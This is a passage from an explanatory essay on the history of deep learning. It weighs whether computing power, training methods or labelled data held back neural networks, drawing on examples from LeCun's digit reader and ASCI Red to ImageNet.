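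After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about as many parameters and operations as the convolutional network, but it did worse. He thinks that several other later inventions matter only in much larger networks, and that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. His experiment therefore counts against the bottleneck claim for postal digits in 1989, but not against the necessity claim for harder tasks.

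### Why deep networks were hard to train

LeCun's digit reader had three hidden layers. In deeper networks, the error signal faded during backpropagation, a problem Hinton later blamed for some of the early failures. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) summarised his finding that, with the usual S-shaped (logistic) function, the signal along a path shrinks at every step backwards whenever the weights are below 4.

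Larger weights do not solve the problem. A weight of 8 carrying an output of 1 brings the next unit's sum to 8, unless something else offsets it, and the slope there is only 0.0003. The weight times the slope is then less than 0.003. Changing all the weights in bigger steps does not help either, because bigger steps magnify the strong signals near the output as much as the faint ones further back.

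Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, traced part of the trouble to the starting weights. Researchers commonly drew them at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Such weights have a variance, or average squared size, of 1/(3n). When all layers have n units, each unit collects n error signals on the way back, so:

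variance of the signal after one layer = n × 1/(3n) = 1/3 of what it was

The typical size of the signal is the square root of the variance, so it is multiplied by 0.577 at each layer. To fix this, they draw the weights from a range √3, or about 1.73, times as wide, which makes the factor exactly 1. The table applies this calculation to ten layers, assuming that the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function centred on zero, has a slope of 1 and that half of the rectified units are active.

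| Function in each unit | Range of starting weights | Factor per layer | Signal left after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ±1/√n | 0.144 | 0.000000004 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | ±1/√n | 0.577 | 0.004 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | ±√3/√n | 1 | 1 |
| Rectified | ±√3/√n | 0.707 | 0.03 |

The remedy changes one number in a program. For layers of 1,000 units, it widens the range of the initial weights from ±0.032 to ±0.055. Cireşan and colleagues used a similar range, ±0.05, in their large digit-recognition networks of the same year. In real networks the slopes are somewhat below 1, so the signal still shrinks from layer to layer. Glorot and Bengio measured a factor of about 0.8 per layer with the new weights and 0.5 with the old ones. Over ten layers, that leaves about a tenth of the signal instead of a thousandth.

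The fading error signal is only part of the explanation, because the correction to a weight also depends on the input that weight carries. With badly scaled weights, the inputs shrink as they move forward through the layers, just as the error signal shrinks as it moves backward. These effects roughly cancel at the start of training, when Glorot and Bengio found that the corrections were about equally large in every layer. The corrections became uneven only as training went on.

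Networks of logistic units failed in another way. Early in training, the outputs of the last hidden layer all dropped to nearly zero, where the function is almost flat, so hardly any error signal could pass. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio also compared final error rates for networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each:

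| Function and starting weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Hyperbolic tangent, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Hyperbolic tangent, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The first task was to name the one or two shapes in a computer-drawn picture. The logistic network did little better than guessing among the nine possible answers. The right function and weights greatly improved accuracy on this task, but added only 2 to 4 percentage points on the photographs. A program could draw unlimited pictures of shapes, whereas the other collections had at most 90,000 training images. Better training methods seem to have helped most when data were unlimited, so a researcher in the 1980s with a few thousand examples would probably have gained less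 from them.

This comparison also needed far more computing power than the remedy. Each network on the shapes task had about 5 million weights and processed at least 50 million pictures, which took about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP in total. At the speed of LeCun's 1989 run, that would have taken 190 years. A smaller experiment could have revealed the fading, and Hochreiter's analysis needed only pencil and paper, but neither would have shown how much the remedy helped.

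### The detour through pretraining

Before these simple remedies caught on, most researchers relied on a more complicated one, the layer-by-layer pretraining that Hinton introduced in 2006. Glorot and Bengio regarded it as a special way of choosing the starting weights. Schmidhuber had used a similar method for a different type of network in 1991. He quotes a claim from the time when pretraining was common that "nobody in their right mind would ever suggest" training deep networks with plain backpropagation.

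The belief that deep networks needed pretraining lasted only a few years. The large digit networks of 2010 were trained without it. Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of rectified units could also reach their best performance without pretraining if they had large labelled datasets. FastML's *Deep learning these days* reprints a comment by the researcher Sander Dieleman, who dates the end of the pretraining era to the early 2010s, when people adopted rectified units and then dropout. He adds that deep networks had become much more like the networks of the 1980s.

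Pretraining revived the field, but simpler methods later replaced it. This weakens the view that deep learning had to wait for a breakthrough in 2006. However, those simpler methods also departed from 1986 practice, and people still had to discover or rediscover them.

### Old ideas and their delays

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber developed their own remedy for fading signals in recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, so that every time step acts like another layer. In their long short-term memory (LSTM), certain units connect to themselves with a weight of exactly 1 and use a function whose slope is 1. The error signal can therefore pass through these units unchanged, and the network could learn links between events more than 1,000 steps apart.

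Skip connections apply the same principle to ordinary layers by adding a layer's input to its output, which gives the error signal a path along which it doesn't shrink. According to Schmidhuber, this made it possible in 2015 to train networks with hundreds of layers, whereas earlier networks had at most a few tens.

Most dates in the next table come from his history. The last column is an estimate from the training times and machine speeds of the period.

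| Idea | First published | Widely adopted | Could machines of the first date have tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1979; with backpropagation, 1987 to 1989 | 2011 to 2012 | Yes, on digits |
| Rectified units | 1969 | about 2009 to 2011 | Yes, but only in small networks, where they may bring little |
| Cross-entropy loss | by 1988 | gradually, after the 1990s | Yes |
| Max-pooling | 1990 | about 2011 | Yes, on digits |
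| Dropout | 1990, in an early form | 2012 | Yes, in about ten days on digits |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 1991 | 2006, then dropped in the early 2010s | Yes, on small tasks |
| Skip connections | 1990s, in the LSTM; 2015 between layers | from 2015 | Only on artificial tasks |
| Rescaled starting weights | 2010 | soon afterwards | Yes, and small tests were possible from 1986 |

The entry for convolution is based on the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer. It ran backpropagation at about two-thirds the speed of LeCun's workstation run, so it could have trained his digit reader in about five days. Researchers in 1979 had not yet combined convolution with backpropagation, and they lacked a collection of labelled digits.

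Some of the first dates are open to dispute. Schmidhuber counts dropout as a version of a 1990 method called the stochastic delta rule, and several of the entries are his own group's work. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, traces rectification only to about 1975 and notes that the early networks did not use rectified units in their modern form. Karpathy suspects that the printed formula for starting weights in LeCun's 1989 paper is missing a square root. If he is right, the group was already scaling its weights to preserve the signal two decades before Glorot and Bengio.

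These methods were published over four decades, but most were adopted between 2009 and 2015. A common cause seems likely, and faster computers are an obvious candidate because several of the methods help mainly in large networks. Larger datasets and the renewed interest in neural networks after 2006 would also explain the pattern.

Slow computers and mistaken beliefs may each have delayed the use of rectified units. The textbook suggests that researchers dropped these units in the 1980s because S-shaped functions may work better in very small networks, the only ones they could train at the time. Karpathy's finding that rectified units barely helped the digit reader is consistent with this. But by the early 2000s, researchers avoided them because of what the textbook calls a "somewhat superstitious belief" that a function must not have a sharp corner. In 2009, Jarrett and others compared several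 design choices in a recognition system and found that rectification mattered most.

The same chapter nevertheless attributes most of the improvement between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and larger networks. The main changes of method it identifies are cross-entropy and rectified units. The attribution to larger datasets and networks is the judgement of three experts, not a measured result, and it does not separate the effects of computing power and data.

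### Language models on old computers

Hobbyists and companies have recently put language models on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but most of these projects run a model trained on modern machines. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token (a word or part of a word) as generating text, and it uses an enormous number of tokens. Most of these projects therefore don't show that the old computers could have trained the models, though some readers take them as evidence that hardware was never the obstacle.

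EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* gives speeds for a Pentium II, a late-1990s processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*, the computer had a 350 MHz processor and 128 megabytes of memory. The last column below assumes that training on a token takes three times as long as producing one.

| Parameters | Tokens produced per second | Time to train on a million tokens |
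|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 21 hours |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 34 days |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | 10 years |

A million tokens is about as much text as ten novels. Large language models now learn from trillions of tokens, and training the largest of the three models on just one trillion would have taken this computer ten million years. The smallest model wrote a story at a comfortable reading speed, so a 1998 computer could have run a simple text generator if someone had supplied the trained weights. SupraLabs reports a similar test from 2026, in which a model with 50 million parameters produced 1.3 tokens per second on a 1 GHz Athlon that was about 26 years old. The machine's owner found the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

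A few projects trained networks on old hardware, but only on artificial puzzles. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer for the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The network learns to reverse a sequence, and Machine Heart's *Training a Transformer on a 1970s PDP‑11 Takes Only 5.5 Minutes* reports that it got every answer right after about 350 training steps. Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* describes how Dave Plummer, a retired Windows developer, then ran the program on a real PDP-11 with a 6 MHz processor and 64 kilobytes of memory.

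For *MacMind*, the programmer hammer32 trained a transformer with 1,216 parameters on a 1989 Macintosh. It had to reorder a list by reversing the binary digits of each item's position, so in a list of eight, the item at position 3 (011) moves to position 6 (110). A program can generate the examples for both puzzles from a simple rule, and a tiny network can learn them. These projects show that 1970s and 1980s machines could run a modern network's training procedure, but not that they could have trained a useful language model, which requires far more parameters and text.

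## What the largest earlier computers could have trained

The hobbyists revived computers that were ordinary for their time. The largest computers of the same decades were thousands of times faster, and by 1997 one of them could have done all the arithmetic for training AlexNet within a week, but it was used to simulate nuclear weapons. "Computers were too slow" can therefore mean either that no machine was fast enough or that neural-network researchers couldn't get access to the machines that were.

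### AlexNet on a supercomputer of 1997

Intel built the supercomputer ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy wanted it to predict, without test explosions, how nuclear weapons age. Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* lists a price of $55 million, 9,072 Pentium Pro processors and nearly 600 billion bytes of memory. Before Intel built the machine, *The Scientist* had put the project's cost at $46 million.

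In December 1996, about three-quarters of the machine reached 1.06 × 10^12 FLOP/s on LINPACK, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations. At that speed, AlexNet's training would have taken:

4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 1.06 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 443,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 days

At a round trillion operations per second, ASCI Red would have taken 5.8 days to perform the 5 × 10^17 FLOP in OpenAI's higher estimate. Either way, it would have needed about as long as the Toronto group's two gaming cards.

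Few programs run as efficiently as LINPACK, so the table repeats the calculation for 30% and 10% of the full machine's peak of 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The last column multiplies each time by six because a team in 1997 would probably have used S-shaped units, which took six times as long as rectified units to reach the same training error in the Toronto group's small trial.

| Assumed speed | FLOP/s | AlexNet's arithmetic | With S-shaped units |
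|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK test | 1.06 × 10^12 | 5 days | 1 month |
| 30% of peak | 5.4 × 10^11 | 10 days | 2 months |
| 10% of peak | 1.8 × 10^11 | 30 days | 6 months |

The 10% row is probably the most realistic. Witbrock and Zagha's program on IBM's GF11 ran at about three-quarters of the working processors' peak, but only because it changed the weights once per pass through the data. Their estimate for more frequent changes works out to 10% to 15% of peak. AlexNet changed its weights after every 128 images, and ASCI Red had 71 processors for each image in a batch of that size. ASCI Red had only about 66 megabytes of memory per processor, while AlexNet's parameters fill 240 megabytes at four bytes each, so several processors would have had to share each copy of the network and keep exchanging partial results.

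Even at 10% of peak, ASCI Red offered far more computing power than neural-network researchers were using. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to systems from before the deep learning era reaches about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which ASCI Red could perform in three minutes at its test speed. The LINPACK demonstration took 6.4 × 10^15 operations, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. Training the Berkeley speech group's largest network in 1998 took about as many operations, spread over three weeks.

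### From GF11 to a cluster of PCs

The same calculation for other machines gives a rough date when training AlexNet became possible. The last column is based on the methods of 2019, which needed 44 times less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

| Machine | Year | Speed (FLOP/s) | AlexNet's arithmetic | With 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF11 | 1989 | 5.4 × 10^9 | 2.8 years | 23 days |
| Two linked Intel Paragons | 1995 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 19 days | 11 hours |
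| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.06 × 10^12 | 5 days | 3 hours |
| Cluster of PCs | 2000 | 1.63 × 10^11 | 33 days | 18 hours |

The speeds for GF11 and the PC cluster come from training neural networks, and the other two come from general speed records. GF11 would have needed about five times as long if the weights had been changed frequently. So no known machine could have trained AlexNet in a reasonable time in 1989, but by about 1995 the fastest one probably could have.

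The factor of 44 comes from both fewer passes through the data and less arithmetic per pass. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of the figure, notes that it would have been 30 if AlexNet had trained for 62 passes instead of 90.

The PC cluster matters most for the argument because a research group built it for neural networks and paid only $150,913, less than half the price of Warp in 1988. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), which appeared online long after the experiment, describes how the group trained a 1.73-million-parameter network to read printed Japanese characters. The run took 57 hours and used 3.1 × 10^16 FLOP, about a fifteenth of AlexNet's total and about 150 times the top of Sevilla and colleagues' early trend.

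The network overfitted and had a poor error rate of 33%. This was one run on one task, but it counts against the claim that computing power was the bottleneck, because the group had far more of it than its contemporaries.

The run also complicates the necessity claim. It used about three times as much compute as 2019 methods need to match AlexNet, so with those methods, the compute used in 2000 would have been enough to recognise photographs at AlexNet's level. The necessity claim holds for AlexNet only in comparison with typical early networks, although it remains secure for today's much larger language models.

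### Sixteen million graphics cards

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates that someone with an unlimited supply of GTX 580 cards, the hardware used to train AlexNet, could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months in 2012. The estimate comes from a simulator built at Epoch AI. Such a run would have used about 200 million times AlexNet's training compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu compare it to the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It would have required 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion at $300 each.

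The difficulty with so many cards is keeping them busy while they exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, set out the theory behind the simulator. For this run, it divides the work in three ways:

- **Data parallelism.** There are 1,024 copies of the network. Each processes different examples, and the copies then add up their gradients so that all of them make the same correction.
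- **Pipeline parallelism.** Each copy is a chain of 32 groups of cards. Each group holds some of the layers and passes its outputs to the next, as on an assembly line.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Within each group, 512 cards share the multiplications of every layer and combine their partial sums.

Multiplying 1,024 by 32 by 512 gives 16,777,216 cards. Every division has a cost. In a simple pipeline with s stages, cards at the end of the chain wait for the first results to arrive, and cards at the start wait for the error signals to come back. If the program cuts each batch of examples into m pieces, the share of time that cards stand idle is:

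idle share = (s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

With 32 stages and 32 pieces, cards are idle 49% of the time. With 310 pieces, the idle share drops to 9%, but each piece may then be too small to use a card's full speed.

Larger batches would help with this, but with diminishing returns, because a larger batch gives a more accurate average gradient and at some point extra accuracy hardly improves the correction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph approximate the improvement from a step with b examples as 1 / (1 + B/b) of the greatest possible, where B depends on the task and on how far training has progressed. A batch of B examples achieves half the maximum and a batch of 2B two-thirds, so doubling the work adds only a third to the improvement. Witbrock and Zagha had the same concern about GF11's infrequent weight changes.

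#### Guesses and later knowledge

Erdil and Besiroglu mark several inputs as speculative. They assume that a card can sustain 85% of its rated speed, that starting a matrix multiplication takes 22.5 microseconds, and that a message between cards takes 5 microseconds to arrive. They also assume eight cards in each computer.

The published number of cards is roughly right on these assumptions. The simulated run stays above 80% of the best sustained speed, or 68% of the rated speed, so about 12 million cards could finish it in 90 days. The published number is higher, probably because the simulator divides the work by powers of two and half as many cards would have been too few. But AlexNet's training ran at only about a third of its cards' rated speed. At that rate, the simulated run would have needed 24 million cards.

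A bigger problem is that the simulation relies on knowledge from after 2012. It assumes a transformer, which researchers introduced only in 2017, and it uses rules from 2022 to size the network and dataset. The pipeline schedules it can use date from 2019 to 2024. The basic ways of dividing the work are older. Witbrock and Zagha had already called it obvious that one could split either the training examples or the network. But the Stanford group's largest system in 2013 had 64 graphics cards, and nobody had software for 260,000 times as many.

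#### Cards, power and data

Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately ignore cost, and the $5 billion covers only the cards. At eight cards per computer, the system would also have needed more than two million computers and a fast network to connect them. AlexNet's cards sold for about $500 when new, and at that price the cards alone would have cost $8.4 billion.

Too few of these cards existed for the run. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, counted 14.5 million desktop cards of all models and makers shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2012. A year earlier the figure was 16.1 million, and Nvidia's share was 63.4% (De Maesschalck, 2012). At that rate, the run would have needed about five months of Nvidia's entire output of desktop cards, and the GTX 580, an expensive model, was only part of that output.

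Nvidia rated the card at 244 watts, so 16.8 million of them would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. The simulator also assumes ideal conditions, in which no card fails. On GF11, with only a few hundred processors, hardware errors were so frequent that Witbrock and Zagha's program replaced implausibly large weight changes with zero.

A rule of thumb from 2022 is to use about 20 training tokens for each parameter. By that rule, a run of this size would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text, which nobody had assembled in 2012.

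An estimate based on a real machine gives a better idea of the full cost. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* uses Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, which cost $97 million, and assumes that it would run at a quarter of its peak speed. It estimates that 10^26 FLOP would cost $12 billion in today's money, but that covers only the run's share of each machine's seven-year life. One Titan would have needed 470 years. Finishing in three months would have taken about 1,900 Titans, which would have cost $185 billion to buy and needed 16 gigawatts of power. Titan's speed rating is for more precise arithmetic than neural networks need, so these figures are probably too high, but $5 billion is clearly too low.

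### Why researchers did not use the fastest machines

Supercomputers were scarce and expensive, and their owners had other uses for them. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest were used mainly for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could do. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" to imitate one person when there were millions of inexpensive people. In his replies to Hanson, he added that most of the early supercomputers went to the laboratories designing nuclear weapons or to the National Security Agency for breaking codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines. Chess programmers got time on some supercomputers only because the makers were testing them before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

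Access was partly a matter of priorities, however. ASCI Red had eight cabinets for splitting the machine so that it could run classified and unclassified work at once. In 1997, Sandia used 1,500 of the machine's processors for 48 hours to simulate a comet hitting the ocean, partly to produce unclassified data for testing graphics software. At 30% of peak speed, the simulation would have taken about 1.5 × 10^16 operations, roughly three times what the Berkeley group's largest speech network needed. A neural network of that size would have fitted into the same slot if someone had made a good enough case for it.

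One run would also have used only a small part of the machine's value. ASCI Red operated from 1997 to 2005, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SC '18 Artifacts Slides for SNL* (2018). Spread over eight years, its purchase price comes to about $19,000 a day. Training AlexNet at 10% of peak speed would have used $570,000 of the purchase price, or $3.4 million with S-shaped units, not counting electricity, staff and later upgrades. A research programme would have needed many such runs, because nobody knew AlexNet's design in advance.

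Programming was another obstacle. According to Sandia, most computer scientists believed until 1988 that even thousands of processors could not make a program more than 50 to 100 times faster. That year, a Sandia team used 1,024 processors to solve three engineering problems a thousand times faster, but it had to develop special methods and software to do so. AI laboratories rarely had people who could do the same.

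Moravec found out how hard this was in 1992, when he tried to move a robot's mapping program to a Connection Machine CM-2 with 4,096 processors during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines. The program repeatedly combined a grid of the robot's sensor readings with a grid for its map, and each new alignment required moving data between distant processors. He tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same work for far less money. He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use".

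His program was not a neural network, and backpropagation suited the machine better. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues, 1989) arranged a network so that each processor exchanged numbers only with its neighbours. Communication then took about a third of the running time. On a machine with 4,096 processors, the size Moravec used, the network trained at 2.5 million connections per second. This was 60 times the speed of LeCun's workstation run, but only two and a half times the speed the Berkeley group reported for a well-programmed workstation of the same year. So even with a suitable problem and a good program, a Connection Machine of this size offered little more than Moravec got.

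Zhang and colleagues projected that the full machine, with 65,536 processors, would reach 40 million connections per second if there were enough training examples to fill it. Their test used 64 pictures of characters, one for each copy of the network.

Ordinary workstations were often the better choice. Moravec ran learning programs on a few dozen at a time, for weeks over holidays when their owners were away, and said many others had done the same. Three dozen workstations, each processing a million connections per second, would do about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP in two weeks, 4,000 times the compute used to train LeCun's digit reader. Researchers in the early 1990s could have had this much computing power at almost no extra cost.

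### A shortage of money or of belief

The idea of a hardware overhang, which the chess experiment measured, comes from forecasts of future AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* stresses that if plenty of hardware exists when the software arrives, there can be a great many powerful systems as soon as there is one. This applies well to networks like AlexNet, because using a trained network takes far less computation than training it. AlexNet took about 1.5 × 10^9 operations to classify one photograph. A single Pentium Pro processor, running at 30% of its peak, could have done that in 25 seconds, given enough memory. After one training run on ASCI Red, anyone with a good PC could therefore have used the network to classify photographs.

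The size of the overhang depends on which machines one counts. The fastest computers could have trained AlexNet about 17 years before anyone did, and a $151,000 cluster could have done so 12 years before. In chess the overhang was a little over ten years, but that figure is for an ordinary PC using methods from decades later, while the AlexNet figures require no methods later than AlexNet's own.

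A discussion titled *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes another form of overhang, in which people have the right algorithm before they have scaled up training as far as they could. The bottleneck claim is about whether neural networks were in this state in the 1990s. Convolution and backpropagation were available, and nobody had tried them at the largest possible size. But the PC cluster's poor result suggests that the recipe was incomplete, and large collections of labelled photographs did not yet exist.

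MIT FutureTech argues that inefficient hardware was the limit, and that earlier researchers could not have made up for it by spending more. This is convincing for a modern language model. MIT FutureTech estimates that 10^26 FLOP would have cost $9 billion trillion on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, many millions of times the world's yearly output. The argument does not hold for AlexNet after 1995, when a national laboratory could have afforded the computation. By 2000, a well-funded university group could have afforded it too.

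In the 1980s, the limit could still have been the machines themselves, because even GF11 would have taken years. By the mid-1990s fast enough machines existed, but researchers lacked computing power because those who had it, or could have paid for it, saw no reason to use it on neural networks. Given the results at the time, that was a reasonable judgement. Cheaper hardware later removed the need to persuade anyone, since two graphics cards cost about $1,000 and a student could run them for a week without asking for a grant. It also allowed repeated attempts, which the writer Gwern Branwen considers essential for finding methods that work. A few days on a borrowed supercomputer would not have allowed them.

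## Whether data was the tighter limit

Sandia's supercomputer could have done the arithmetic for AlexNet in 1997, but nobody had a million labelled photographs to train it on. The delay may therefore have been due more to a lack of data than to a lack of computing speed. Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (2025) calls data "the missing ingredient" in neural networks. This explanation is strongest for image recognition from the mid-1990s onwards. It fits speech recognition less well, and it hardly fits the 1980s, when a workstation could not have processed that many pictures.

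### Why a large network needs many examples

Curve fitting shows how a network overfits, meaning that it learns accidental details of its training examples. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, each with a small random error. A line has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit only the trend. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it bends to fit the random errors and may be far off between the points. With a thousand measurements, the same polynomial could not fit each error and would stay close to the line.

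*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a rough estimate of how much information AlexNet's training labels carried. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits, since 2^10 is about 1,000. The labels of 1.2 million photographs therefore carry about 12 million bits, which was too little to set AlexNet's 60 million parameters without considerable overfitting. The table applies the same estimate to other cases, the last of which is hypothetical. Caltech 101 was a well-known collection of about 9,000 pictures from the early 2000s.

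| Network and training set | Examples | Bits in the labels | Parameters | Parameters per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 7,291 | 24,000 | 9,760 | 0.4 |
| AlexNet on the ImageNet contest | 1.2 million | 12 million | 60 million | 5 |
| Largest plain digit network, 2010 | 60,000 | 200,000 | 12 million | 61 |
| AlexNet on Caltech 101 | 9,000 | 60,000 | 60 million | 1,000 |

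The count is only a guide, because the digit network of 2010 did very well with 61 parameters per bit when trained on distorted versions of its examples. But the count shows why a faster machine alone would have helped little with photographs. By the learning-curve formula that Bell Labs used in 1993, increasing the number of examples a hundredfold reduces the error due to overfitting at least tenfold.

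### How ImageNet was made

Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, built Caltech 101 during her doctorate and checked the pictures herself over a few months. According to Understanding AI, she noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. In 2007 she started work at Princeton on a far larger image collection, meant to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. In *Where have we been?* (2017), a set of slides on the project's history, Li and Jia Deng present overfitting as the problem that turned Li's attention from models to data.

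Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, where a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set a target of about 50 million pictures, with 500 to 1,000 in each category. Search engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the group varied the wording and translated its queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

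People therefore had to check the candidates. Li and her student Deng first thought of hiring undergraduates, and their slides give an estimate of the work:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 checkers ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years without a break

They also considered letting programs help with the selection, but decided that such a dataset could be no better than the algorithms of the day. Instead, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

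Each worker saw the definition of a category and marked the pictures that matched it. Workers made mistakes and disagreed about unusual categories, so the group had at least ten of them vote on a sample from each category and calculated how reliable a given set of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The group then used a program to collect votes on each remaining picture until they were reliable enough. In an independent check, 99.7% of the labels were right.

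The next table compares the result with earlier collections. Some of the figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

| Collection | Year | Pictures | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's postal digits | 1989 | 9,298 | 10 |
| MNIST digits | 1998 | 70,000 | 10 |
| Caltech 101 | 2004 | about 9,000 | 101 |
| PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest | 2010 | 19,737 | 20 |
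| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 1,461,406 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, complete | 2010 | about 14 million | about 22,000 |

Colleagues doubted the project. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and the main computer-vision conference accepted it only as a poster in 2009. Olga Russakovsky, who joined as a graduate student, told Princeton Engineering that prestige came from building models and that most people did not see why collecting data would be interesting.

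The contest that Li's group started in 2010 at first seemed to prove the doubters right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. A huge collection of labelled photographs therefore did little for the methods most researchers were using. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, argues that a large dataset does not drive progress by itself and credits the shared contest, which let everyone compare methods on the same pictures. It gives these winning error rates, by the contest's five-guess rule:

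| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, without extra photographs | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The contest's training set hardly changed in these years. It had 1.26 million pictures in 2010 and 1.28 million from 2012 on, while the error fell by a factor of more than twelve. Better methods and more computing power must account for nearly all of that improvement. The full ImageNet collection was also available, but Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most researchers still used only about a million of its 15 million pictures. So once ImageNet existed, a shortage of labelled photographs no longer held back progress on this task.

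Someone might have built a smaller version earlier. For the contest's 1,000 categories, Li and Deng's formula gives 15 million seconds, or about 4,200 hours, two years' work for one person. The formula assumes a very optimistic pace of two pictures a second, but at a tenth of that speed twenty people could do the job in a year. A government laboratory that could buy a $55 million computer in the 1990s could have paid for that. Finding ten million digital photographs would have been much harder then than in 2009, when the photo-sharing site Flickr alone held more than 3 billion.

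### Old algorithms and new datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross (2016), in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, argued from dates that data had been the limit across AI. He took six well-publicised advances and compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset:

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
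| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | 0 years |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises photographs | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | | 18.2 years | 2.7 years |

The averages match his summary of about eighteen years for algorithms and less than three for datasets. He inferred that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that useful algorithms often lie in the literature until someone collects the data for them.

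Wissner-Gross chose only six cases, and chose them because they were famous successes, so large datasets that led to no breakthrough are missing. One of these is TinyImages, a 2008 collection of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. It was several times larger than ImageNet, but Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 25% of the pictures in a typical category were usable. Only the last two advances in the table used neural networks. The claim that speech recognition reached human level in 1994 is also doubtful, since the best systems of 1998 still got more than 13% of the words in news broadcasts wrong.

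His way of dating also favours his conclusion. He dates an algorithm from its first publication, even when the system used a much later variant, but he dates some datasets from their latest update. GoogLeNet's algorithm is 25 years old if dated from convolution, but two years old if dated from dropout, which GoogLeNet also used. AlexNet was trained on the same photographs two years earlier and made more than twice as many errors, so the dataset cannot explain GoogLeNet's lower error rate.

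A dataset used as a test will nearly always look new, because nobody can set a record on it before it exists and researchers move on once they have solved it. Hardware would look new too, since teams generally use recent machines, so with a column for its age, one could argue in the same way that computing power was the limit. Deep Blue owed most of its speed to its chess chips, so its collection of grandmaster games was probably not the deciding factor. The Atari program produced its own examples by playing and could get more by running for longer.

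### Three hundred million pictures

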